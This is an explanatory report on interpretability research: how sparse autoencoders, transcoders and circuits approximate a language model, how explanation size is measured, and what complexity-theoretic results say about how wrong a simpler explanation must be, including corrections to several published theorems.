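# Explaining a large neural network with a simpler model: what the explanation misses, and whether it can predict or bound the network's behaviour

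## What does it mean to explain a large network with a smaller model?

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, called parameters or weights, are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of them. A person can read every weight of an openly published model and still not know why it answers a question as it does. Interpretability research tries to find out why, often by building a second object that is easier to inspect, such as a dictionary of the patterns inside the network, a diagram of the parts that carry out one task, or a paragraph of English. In this report, the network under study is the *target model* and the second object is an *explanation*.

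Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, accept any statement that gives some information about the thing explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

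Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{Attention}(x_{\text{pre}}, \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

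The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one token at a time. Each sublayer adds its output to the running vector, called the residual stream, which is therefore the sum of the starting vector and every output so far. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for each possible next token. An *activation* is the vector that the target model computes at one layer for one token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, a residual-stream activation has 2,304 numbers.

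A single number in an activation seldom means anything by itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of the text than it has neurons, each as its own direction in the space of activations. This works because only a few properties are present at a time. If the network does this, we should be able to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

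A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns to do this rewriting. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an encoder turns the activation $x$, with $n$ numbers, into a code $f$ with $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. A decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

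Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of $f$ gives its strength. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. ReLU, the early choice, zeroes the negative entries. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest. JumpReLU zeroes entries below a threshold, which is learned separately for each entry. A *feature* is a direction together with the inputs on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for which 81% of the tokens that activated it were in Arabic script, compared with 0.13% of all training tokens.

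Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the *reconstruction error*, and the first term is its squared length. The second term adds up the entries of the code, so each active feature increases the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues directly penalise the number of non-zero entries, usually called L0. Neither version of the loss depends on the target model's output or on whether a person can understand the features. Researchers hope that sparse codes will be both relevant to that output and readable, but they have to check this afterwards.

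*Splicing* is the basic check of relevance. It involves running the target model up to the SAE's layer, replacing the activation with its reconstruction, and running the remaining layers on the reconstruction. The usual score is the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability the model assigned to the actual next token. Another score, the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), takes less compute because it doesn't require running the later layers. It is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU for SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of single sublayers, but splicing into the residual stream consistently raised the loss more. They conjecture that this is because everything from earlier layers has to pass through the residual stream.

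### Transcoders and circuits

A *transcoder* has the same encoder and decoder architecture as an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and is trained to predict the MLP's output, so the error term in its loss becomes $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2$. This makes it easier to trace a computation from layer to layer. With SAEs before and after an MLP, the link between an early feature and a later one runs through many neurons and changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues show that with transcoders, the direct contribution of an early feature to a later one is the early feature's activation multiplied by a number that depends only on the transcoders' weights. Cross-layer transcoders, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines them, learn jointly to predict contributions to the outputs of all later MLPs. A target model that runs with such substitutes in place of its own parts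 is called a *replacement model*.

A *circuit* is a part of the target model's computational graph (a diagram of its components, with arrows showing which feed into which) that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on one task. In a common test case, used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), Alice and Bob go to the store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model has to supply "Bob". A circuit for this task would contain the components that bring "Bob" to the end of the sentence. Dunefsky and colleagues search backwards from a late feature. They compute how much each earlier feature and attention head contributed to it, keep the largest contributors, and repeat the process from those. The resulting circuit omits minor contributors to the task and may not apply to other tasks.

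### The worry

All these objects leave something out by design, and the omitted part may determine how the network behaves in the cases that matter.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who has worked on models for medicine and criminal justice, wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that "explanations must be wrong." By an explanation she means a second model that copies most of the behaviour of a black box. If the copy were perfect, people could use it and discard the black box. So a copy that people keep alongside the original must be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it differs on the other 10%, and a judge or doctor cannot tell whether a particular case is in that 10%.

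Rudin also objects that an explanation can match a model's outputs everywhere and still compute them differently. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, with race among the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can closely match COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Rudin's earlier objection concerns *fidelity*, which is how closely the explanation's outputs match the target model's on a stated set of inputs. This one concerns *mechanistic faithfulness*, which is whether the explanation reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the target model.

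The argument about fidelity has a disputable premise. Two models may compute the same function in different forms, and one form may be far easier to follow, as a formula is easier to follow than a table of its values. A perfect and readable copy is therefore possible in principle. Rudin grants this in a parenthesis, where she says that the original model would then count as interpretable. Her argument therefore also depends on the claim that the networks people worry about have no such readable form, or none that anyone can find. Later authors have proved theorems on when simplification must reduce accuracy. Rudin recommends avoiding black boxes altogether, since simple models often do about as well on tabular data with meaningful columns. That isn't currently possible for language, because nobody has a simple model that writes and reasons as well as a large language model.

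Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that an explanation of a given form has to compress more as models grow. Early user studies found that too much information overwhelms people and undermines an explanation, so explanations can't keep growing with the models. Anything short of a complete listing of parameters and activations leaves out part of what went into a prediction. Sarkar does not conclude that explanation is pointless. The equations of fluid flow ignore individual particles, and astronomers predicted the planets' motions well for centuries using epicycles that do not exist. How much the lost information matters depends on how much it affects the model's behaviour, which can't be determined from the amount lost.

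### Three measures of size

An explanation can be smaller than its target model by one measure and larger by another. *Parameter count* is the number of weights. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to write an object down under a stated encoding, and it can be far lower than the parameter count suggests. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some sparse autoencoders (SAEs) whose decoders stayed fixed at random starting values. Such a decoder has as many weights as a trained one, but it can be written down as a random-number program and its seed. *Bits per token* is the number of bits needed to send the code for a single activation to someone who already has the decoder.

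Ayonrinde and colleagues connect the last two measures through a sender and a receiver. The sender transmits the decoder once and then one sparse code per token, and the description length is the total. With L0 active features from a dictionary of $D$, a code needs at most about

$$\text{L0}\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits: $\log_2 D$ to name each active feature and $B$ for its strength.

Ordinary SAEs can have more parameters in total than the model they explain, even when only a small fraction of their features are active on each token. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an activation width of 2,304 and a dictionary of 73,728 features, of which 160 are active per token in one setting. The encoder and decoder each have 2,304 × 73,728 weights, or about 170 million, so one SAE has about 340 million. Twenty-six such SAEs, one per layer, would have about 8.8 billion parameters,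 more than three times the model's roughly 2.6 billion.

The code does, however, take fewer bits per token than the raw activation. At 16 bits per number, the activation takes 2,304 × 16 = 36,864 bits. With 8 bits per strength, the formula gives 160 × (8 + 16.2), or roughly 3,870 bits, for the code. That includes bits for the order in which the features are listed, which carries no information. Without them, the code takes about 2,900 bits, less than a twelfth of the raw activation. Part of the saving comes only from coarser rounding. At 8 bits per number, the activation would take 18,432 bits, still about six times the code. The code also reconstructs the activation only approximately. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the same caveat for their own example, an SAE on the older model GPT-2. That SAE's code takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for the activation, and explains 93% of the variance.

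The total description length depends on how much text the explanation covers. At 16 bits per weight, the Gemma decoder alone takes 2.7 billion bits, and the bits saved on the codes offset this after about 80,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. These figures are for the activations of only one layer. An explanation that has to run without the target model needs more parts, and *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* counts them all: decoders, input and output adapters, rules for where the explanation applies, corrections, and the certificate used to check it.

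Collections of SAEs are large. Lieberum and colleagues produced SAEs with hundreds of billions of parameters in total for three models of at most 27 billion parameters each. The successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), has over a trillion for models in the same size range. These totals include many alternative SAEs for the same layer, so a single explanation uses fewer parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team has since deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs, though it still publishes SAEs for others to use. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes work on a new SAE variant.

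A short code is not always a readable one, nor is a sparse code always short. Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure of total information to guide their training and gave it up, because it did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. Ayonrinde and colleagues had more luck with images of handwritten digits, where the shortest description used features that resembled pen strokes, but digits are a much easier case than language. They also consider the sparsest dictionary possible, with one entry for every 128-token text. Only one feature is ever active, yet naming it takes about 2,000 bits by their formula, more than the ordinary SAE needs. (They print 13,993, apparently from multiplying two terms that the formula adds.)

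### From an activation to a person's prediction

Bits per token measures how much information a machine needs when it already has the decoder. A person does not hold 170 million weights in mind, so the explanation has to go through further steps, each of which can lose information.

The reconstruction error measures what is lost when a sparse code replaces the activation. Labelling the code's features in words loses more, and how much depends on how well someone can describe each feature. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature from texts on which the feature was active, then use the description to predict the feature's strength on other texts. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual strength. The first five features of one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature with the negative score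 was labelled "actions performed by a subject or object", which sounds sensible, so even a plausible label needs to be tested. These are only five features from a small model in 2023, so they don't indicate the quality of labels today.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the description of the code as the description of the activation, and measures its conciseness by the code's length in bits. This length doesn't measure how well the words fit.

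A person must then use the labels to predict what the model will do. With 160 active features at a single token and layer, there are 12,720 pairs, too many for anyone to check for interactions. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require *independent additivity*, which means that the explanation of a set of features should be the sum of the explanations of its members. An SAE meets this requirement when reconstructing the activation, because its decoder is linear. But the network's later layers are nonlinear, so two features may have a joint effect on the output that neither label suggests.

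A recent method replaces the sparse code with prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The reconstructions account for 60 to 80% of the variance. The texts also contain made-up details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, the text may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Both networks start as copies of the target model, with the second cut off at the layer the activation comes from, so the text is short but the networks that write and decode it have a huge number of parameters. The reconstruction score measures what a network can recover from the text, which may be more or less than a human reader takes from it.

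### Predicting and bounding

A person who has good labels and reasons from them correctly might use the result to predict the target model's behaviour or to bound it. *Predicting* behaviour means stating what the model will do on an input before running it, and fidelity is the natural score. *Bounding* behaviour means establishing that some quantity, such as the rate of harmful answers, cannot exceed a given value over a stated set of inputs.

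Known fidelity yields a crude bound at no extra cost. A harmful answer from the target model is either one that the explanation also gives or a case where the two disagree, so

$$P(\text{target harmful}) \le P(\text{explanation harmful}) + P(\text{disagreement})$$

If the explanation never gives a harmful answer and disagrees with the target model on 0.1% of requests, the target model answers at most 0.1% of requests harmfully. At ten million requests a day, that could still be ten thousand harmful answers. An explanation with Rudin's 90% agreement disagrees with the model in a tenth of all cases. That may be tolerable in a guide to what a black box usually does, but it makes the explanation close to worthless as an assurance to one defendant. The bound also holds only for inputs from the source used to measure the disagreement, so it no longer applies once people start searching for inputs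 that break the model.

A bound can in turn be a poor prediction. A proof that a network for adding two-digit numbers errs on at most 3% of pairs does not show which pairs it gets wrong or what it answers for them. Leaving out part of the network makes a prediction less accurate in proportion to how often that part changes the output. A bound stays valid if the argument for it assumes the worst about whatever is left out, though the bound may then be too loose to use. If the argument assumes without proof that the omitted part does nothing, it does not establish a bound.

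## Must a simpler explanation be wrong somewhere?

In arguing that explanations must be wrong, Rudin assumed that the networks people worry about have no perfect, readable copy. Turning the argument into a theorem requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how the model is written down. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity.

### The complexity gap theorem

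The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function $g$, written $K(g)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. Changing the programming language changes $K(g)$ by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with an interpreter, and the same interpreter works for every function. A table of random answers almost never has a program much shorter than the table. The first million digits of π look just as random, but a few lines of code can produce them.

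Rao treats the target model and the explanation as two functions, $f$ and $g$, from inputs to outputs. The complexity gap theorem is then:

$$\text{if } K(g) < K(f), \text{ then } f(x) \ne g(x) \text{ for at least one input } x.$$

To prove it, suppose that $g$ agreed with $f$ on every input. The shortest program for $g$ would then also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could be at most $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption. (Rao requires the gap to exceed a constant, but the proof works without one.)

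The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model's function, which may be far shorter than the file of weights. Two networks that compute the same function have the same Kolmogorov complexity, even if one has a thousand times as many weights. So an explanation can be a thousand times smaller than a network and still match it everywhere, if the network's function has a program that short. For a given network, nobody knows whether it does. Writing a short program for the function shows that $K(f)$ is at most that program's length, but no general procedure can show that no shorter one exists. Using the theorem to show that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere therefore still requires a version of Rudin's assumption, namely that $K(f)$ is large.

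### How small the error can be

An explanation can be much simpler than the function it explains and still be wrong on very few inputs. For example, a function might take 1,000-bit inputs and answer "no" to all of them except one, chosen at random. Its program has to contain that input, so it takes about 1,000 bits. The program "always answer no" takes a few bits and is wrong on only one of the $2^{1000}$ inputs. Two functions of nearly equal complexity can also disagree on every input, because swapping "yes" and "no" in all of a function's answers changes its complexity by only a few bits.

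The single exception might be a password that unlocks harmful behaviour, which random testing would almost never find, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the error there rather than on some harmless input. Rao also claims that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-interpretable explanations and negligible error. The gap theorem alone can't support this, since one wrong answer in $2^{1000}$ is negligible when error is averaged over inputs.

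Rao also gives a lower bound on the largest error. If $d$ measures the distance between two outputs, any explanation that is too short satisfies

$$\text{worst error} \;\ge\; \min_{x,\; y \ne f(x)} d(f(x), y).$$

For yes/no answers, a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, so the right-hand side is 1 and the bound adds nothing to the fact that some answer is wrong. For outputs that can be any real number, $y$ can be arbitrarily close to $f(x)$, so the right-hand side is zero. For example, a program that computes $f(x) = ax$ exactly for $x$ between 0 and 1, where $a$ is a decimal fraction with a million random digits, has to contain $a$ and so takes about 3.3 million bits. A program that uses only the first ten digits of $a$ takes a few dozen bits and is never wrong by more than $10^{-10}$. A language model's output probabilities are also real-valued, apart from hardware rounding.

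An explanation with complexity below $K(f)$ can have an average error of zero on some input distributions, contrary to Rao's claim that its average error is above zero on every distribution. Suppose that $f$ answers "no" to every input beginning with 0 and gives random answers to the others, so that $K(f)$ is enormous. If the distribution contains only inputs beginning with 0, the explanation "always answer no" makes no errors.

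The mistake is in the part of the proof about distributions that leave out some inputs. Rao constructs a function $f'$ that agrees with $f$ on the distribution's inputs and does something simple elsewhere. Rao argues that if $f'$ had a short program, that program plus a list of corrections for the remaining inputs would describe $f$ more briefly than the shortest program for $f$. But the list of corrections can be as long as the shortest program for $f$. In the example, the list is half of the answer table, so there is no contradiction.

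The exception matters for language models because almost all possible token sequences are gibberish that no ordinary user would type. An explanation of how a model handles ordinary text doesn't need any bits to describe the model's responses to gibberish, however erratic they are. But such an explanation gives no information about those responses, and people who attack models try gibberish.

### How many bits a given accuracy takes

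*Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the minimum number of bits needed to describe something when some error is allowed. Rao uses it for another lower bound, which is that an explanation with average error $\delta$ needs at least as many bits as the minimum for that error, up to a constant.

A small example shows what this means. Let a function take 10-bit inputs, of which there are 1,024, and let a coin flip decide each yes/no answer. The full answer table takes 1,024 bits. An explanation that may be wrong on a fraction $\delta$ of inputs will serve for every table that differs from its own answers in at most that fraction of places. There are about $2^{1024\,h(\delta)}$ such tables, where

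$$h(\delta) = -\delta \log_2 \delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta).$$

There are $2^{1024}$ tables, so covering them all takes at least $2^{1024(1-h(\delta))}$ explanations. Singling out one of that many takes $1{,}024\,(1-h(\delta))$ bits. Shannon showed that a well-chosen set of explanations can come close to this limit. The table below compares the limit with a cruder method, which stores some answers and guesses the rest, getting half of the guesses right.

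| Accuracy | Bits at the limit | Bits with storing and guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 193 | 512 |
| 90% | 544 | 819 |
| 99% | 941 | 1,004 |
| 100% | 1,024 | 1,024 |

So even a random function, which has no pattern, has an explanation that is 75% accurate and less than a fifth as long as the full table. An explanation that is 99% accurate is only 8% shorter than the table.

These figures contradict another of Rao's theorems, at least as the April 2025 text states it. Under that theorem, any explanation of a random yes/no function on $n$-bit inputs is wrong on at least a quarter of inputs if it is no longer than about $2^n - n$ bits. With $n = 10$, 75% accuracy would then take more than 1,000 bits. Even the crude method refutes this for large $n$, because a program that stores three quarters of the answers and guesses the rest is wrong on only about an eighth of inputs.

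The error comes from a step that adds up probabilities. Rao correctly shows that any fixed explanation reaches 75% accuracy on a random function with probability at most $e^{-2^n/8}$, which is about $2^{-0.18 \times 2^n}$. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations of at most $k$ bits, so the chance that at least one of them does so is below

$$2^{k+1} \times 2^{-0.18 \times 2^n}.$$

The product is small only when $k$ is below about $0.18 \times 2^n$. When $k$ is close to $2^n$, the product is far larger than 1 and so gives no limit. The argument does support a weaker theorem, that explanations shorter than about 18% of the table are wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. For $n = 10$, that covers explanations of up to 173 bits, not far below the 193 in the table.

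In the coin-flip example, each extra bit improves accuracy less than the one before. If this held generally, it would be a good reason to stop at a moderately detailed explanation. Rao's theorem for smooth functions states that beyond some threshold of complexity, the gains from extra bits never increase. This is trivially true when the threshold is $K(f)$, because an explanation with $K(f)$ bits already has no error and further bits gain nothing. With that threshold, the theorem doesn't apply to explanations simpler than the model.

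For some functions, partial explanations are nearly worthless. One example is a function of 1,000 input bits that outputs whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A full description takes about 1,000 bits, one for each input bit to show whether it belongs to the subset. Any two different functions of this kind agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a single explanation can be 75% accurate for at most four of them. Covering all $2^{1000}$ subsets therefore takes at least $2^{998}$ explanations, and specifying one of those takes about 998 bits, only two fewer than the full description. The accuracy lost by a short explanation thus depends on the function's structure as well as its complexity.

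### Explaining one neighbourhood

An explanation takes fewer bits if it covers the model only near a particular input. Rao analyses such explanations for *Lipschitz* functions, whose outputs at any two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between those inputs. The inputs are points in a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

An explanation of the whole function can divide the cube into small cells and store one output value for each. To stay within $\delta$ of the function everywhere, it needs about $(L/\delta)^d$ cells, ignoring factors that depend only on $d$, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Some Lipschitz functions need far fewer, although Rao presents the growth as a feature of Lipschitz functions in general. A constant function, for example, is Lipschitz, and a single number explains it. The lower bound that Rao offers to confirm the growth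 is too weak to show that it is exponential. It states that an explanation of $k$ bits has a worst error of at least about $L/2^{k/d}$. Even if this held for every Lipschitz function, an error of $\delta$ would require only about $d \log_2(L/\delta)$ bits, which grows in proportion to the dimension.

Explaining some Lipschitz functions to within $\delta$ takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the dimension. Suppose we divide the cube into cells slightly wider than $2\delta/L$ and consider functions with a bump in each cell, pointing up or down, as steep as $L$ allows. Two such functions differ by more than $2\delta$ in any cell where their bumps point in opposite directions, so no explanation can be within $\delta$ of both. The explanation therefore has to specify the direction of every bump, which takes one bit per cell.

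A local explanation only has to hold within a distance $r$ of the chosen input. The best local explanation can't do worse there than the best global explanation of the same length, because the global one also applies in that neighbourhood. Rao also claims that a local explanation needs only about $\log(Lr/\delta)$ bits, with no exponential dependence on the dimension. He gives this as a reason why LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for explaining individual predictions, are more tractable than global explanation.

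The claim is right when $r$ is at most $\delta/L$, because the output then changes by no more than $\delta$ within the neighbourhood and one number is enough. For a larger $r$, Rao divides the neighbourhood into about $(Lr/\delta)^d$ regions and describes a program that finds an input's region and returns the value for that region. Rao counts the bits for $L$, $r$ and $\delta$ but not the bits for those values. The function with bumps needs about one bit per region, so the exponential dependence on $d$ remains.

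A local explanation can still be much smaller than a global one. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.01$ and three dimensions, a global explanation stores about a million values, while one for a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 stores about a thousand. The local explanation is smaller only because it leaves the rest of the cube unexplained. Filling the cube takes about a thousand such neighbourhoods, and their explanations together store about a million values again. In the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma-2-2B's activations, doubling the radius multiplies the worst-case number of values by $2^{2304}$, so a local explanation can cover a sizeable neighbourhood only if the function is much simpler there than in the worst case.

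### Explaining a single output

An explanation can be narrower still and cover only one prompt. There is something to explain even then, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit for this case. They call an explanation $e_x$ of the model's behaviour on prompt $x$ *completely faithful* if a fixed program can compute from it the probability $Q(y \mid x)$ of any answer $y$, to any requested precision. With small terms left out, their inequality is

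$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) \;+\; |e_x| \;\ge\; C(y \mid x),$$

where $|e_x|$ is the explanation's length in bits. The first term is the log perplexity, which is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. On the right, $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $y$ when given $x$. The terms left out are a constant and one that grows with the logarithm of the explanation's length. The same inequality holds for averages over prompts and their correct answers.

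To see why, suppose someone has the prompt $x$ and the explanation. They can compute the model's probabilities, and with a standard code they then need about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ more bits to identify the answer $y$. The explanation and these bits together form a program that outputs $y$ from the prompt, so together they can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex task (high average $C$), a model that performs well (low log perplexity), an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. They don't define interpretability, but assume only that an interpretable explanation has to be short, and they support this with reading speeds. A person reading nonstop at 238 words a minute would read about 4 billion bits a year. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, at 8 bits each, come to 56 billion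 bits, or 14 years of reading. A long but repetitive explanation does not avoid the conflict, because a short program could generate it. Since the tasks are complex and users want both good performance and interpretable explanations, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness. They say researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators should expect every explanation to be incomplete.

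The inequality is much weaker than this conclusion suggests. A 500-word answer has about 3,000 characters, or 21,000 bits at 7 bits per character. A program can always contain the answer and print it, so $C(y \mid x)$ is at most about 21,000 bits. The inequality therefore never implies that an explanation of the model's behaviour on this prompt must be longer than the answer, which takes two minutes to read. For a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the upper bound is about 25 million bits. That is too much for a person to read, but it is less than a two-thousandth of the 56 billion bits in the weights.

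The log perplexity also takes up much of that ceiling. When many answers are equally good, or an image contains random grain, even a perfect model gives each particular output a low probability. Suzuki and Wang note that if the right-hand side counted only this kind of unpredictability, the inequality would put no limit on the explanation's length. The explanation has to supply only what is complex yet predictable for the model. For example, if someone asks for the text of the Gettysburg Address and the model recites it with near certainty, the explanation has to contain the speech in some form.

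They show only that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single prompt. Applying the same proof to many prompts at once gives a stronger result. Suppose a model correctly answers a million unrelated questions, each with 1,000 equally plausible answers. A list of the correct answers takes about 10 million bits, and no program can compress it much. If the model is nearly certain of each answer, the log perplexity contributes almost nothing, and a completely faithful explanation needs about 10 million bits, or 22 hours of reading.

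Suzuki and Wang leave incomplete faithfulness to future work, but their proof also works with the explanation's own probabilities in place of the model's. An explanation with only 9 million bits would have a total log perplexity of at least a million bits over the million questions. This could happen if it gave each correct answer a probability of one half, or if it answered 900,000 questions perfectly and guessed at the rest. Users could rely on the explanation for particular questions only in the second case, and only if they knew which questions it covered.

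An explanation that must also reproduce the model's internal states may face a higher limit. Suzuki and Wang note that their argument covers this case if one treats the internal states as part of the output. In Gemma-2-2B, the residual-stream activations for a single token take up to 958,000 bits across the 26 layers, so the limit can rise quickly with the length of the text.

### Are trained networks like random tables?

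All these limits depend on the target model's function being complex. Suzuki and Wang accept that their four conditions would not conflict if a short program could do the task well. They doubt that such a program exists for language, because nobody could generate good text before large language models, but they call this a hypothesis that no calculation can confirm.

Lucius Bushnaq, then an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, argued in a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), that the success of neural networks suggests they can be described more simply. Neural networks can work well on new data even when they have more weights than there were training examples. According to Bushnaq, Bayesian statistics implies that a function which fits its training data and keeps working on new data must have a short description.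 If that description is shorter than the training data, and the data are smaller than the network, the algorithm inside the network must be shorter than the weights. He contrasts such a network with a polynomial that has 175 billion coefficients, as many as GPT-3 has weights. Fitted to the same text, the polynomial would use all its coefficients as a lookup table and fail on new sentences.

Part of this is a theorem. There are few short programs, so one is unlikely to fit a large body of data by luck. If a program of $k$ bits fits $m$ randomly chosen examples, its error rate on new examples is, with high probability, at most about $0.7\,k/m$. A million-bit program that fits a hundred million examples would be wrong on less than 1% of new ones.

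But the theorem is that simple functions generalise, and Bushnaq needs the converse. If we flip a simple rule's answer on a random 1% of all possible inputs, the result is still right on about 99% of new inputs, so it generalises well. Yet an exact description has to list the exceptions, which takes about 0.08 bits for every possible input. Good performance on new data shows at most that a simpler function approximates the network on data of that kind. The network's function may still contain as many irregularities as its weights can store.

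Developers now train language models on many more tokens than the models have weights. Google trained Gemma-2-2B, which has 2.6 billion weights, on about 2 trillion tokens. So an algorithm could be much shorter than the training text and still be as long as the weights.

Bushnaq also argues, without relying on the amount of data, that a network can be simpler than its number of weights suggests. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. *Singular learning theory*, a branch of statistics that deals with such models, counts fewer effective parameters when these settings form a line, and fewer still when they form a plane. But settings that fit the training data equally well may differ on other inputs, so a description that ignores their differences may not be exact there.

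None of this shows how much shorter the algorithm is. Gemma-2-2B's weights take up about 42 billion bits at 16 bits each. A perfect description a tenth as long would confirm Bushnaq's claim but would still take a year to read, though people might be able to use it without reading all of it.

Facts are the clearest case of something that doesn't compress. In the debate, Segerie compared a network's knowledge to the chess endgames that strong players memorise, which may have no short description. Bushnaq agreed that some parts of GPT-3 "just store data", such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother, but he doesn't think this makes the network hard to understand. In his view, one can set the stored facts aside, like data on a hard disk, and study the rest of the algorithm, including how it selects which fact to look up.

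This would shorten what a person has to learn, but predicting the answer to a factual question would still require the stored fact. It also assumes that a network's facts can be separated from the rest of its computation, which may not be possible if the same weights both store facts and process them.

People may also be unable to find a short algorithm even if one exists. In 2023 Bushnaq would name only one network that researchers had probably reverse-engineered correctly, a small transformer trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. He thought language models could be reverse-engineered too, and that this would be no harder than many scientific problems people have already solved. Segerie thought it would be easier to write such a system from scratch. He pointed to the circuit found in GPT-2 for choosing between two names in a sentence, as in the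 Alice and Bob example. The description of that circuit was already very long and still didn't account for all of the model's performance on the task.

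## How much of the model's behaviour is lost when an autoencoder stands in for part of it?

Nobody knows how short an exact description of a language model would be. It is easier to measure how much an approximate one loses, for example by replacing some of the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of them. The same SAE can look nearly perfect on one score and poor on another.

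### Scores for a spliced model

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is calculated without the model's output, so an error of a given size counts the same whether it changes the output a lot or not at all. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) therefore also measures two changes in the output after splicing.

One of these is the rise in cross-entropy loss, usually given in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A rise of 0.1 nats means that the probability of the actual next token falls by about 10% on a typical token. This score doesn't measure how the probabilities of the other possible tokens change. Suppose the next word in a text is "blue", and the target model gives "blue" a probability of 50%, "grey" 40% and "green" 10%. If splicing changes these to 50%, 10% and 40%, the cross-entropy on this word stays the same, although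 the model's predictions are quite different. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, better predictions on some can also offset worse predictions on others.

The other change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target model's probabilities $p$ and the spliced model's probabilities $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so changes on different tokens can't cancel out to zero. In the example it is about 0.42 nats. This score is the better choice for someone who wants to know what the target model will do, and not just how well it predicts text.

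Neither number has an obvious scale. Is a rise of 0.2 nats large? Several early studies, including that of Bricken and colleagues, answered by comparing the splice with a much cruder intervention, in which they set the activation to zero. The *share of loss recovered* is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{target}}},$$

where the three terms are the losses with a zeroed activation, with the reconstruction, and with the original. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that is no better than zeros scores 0%.

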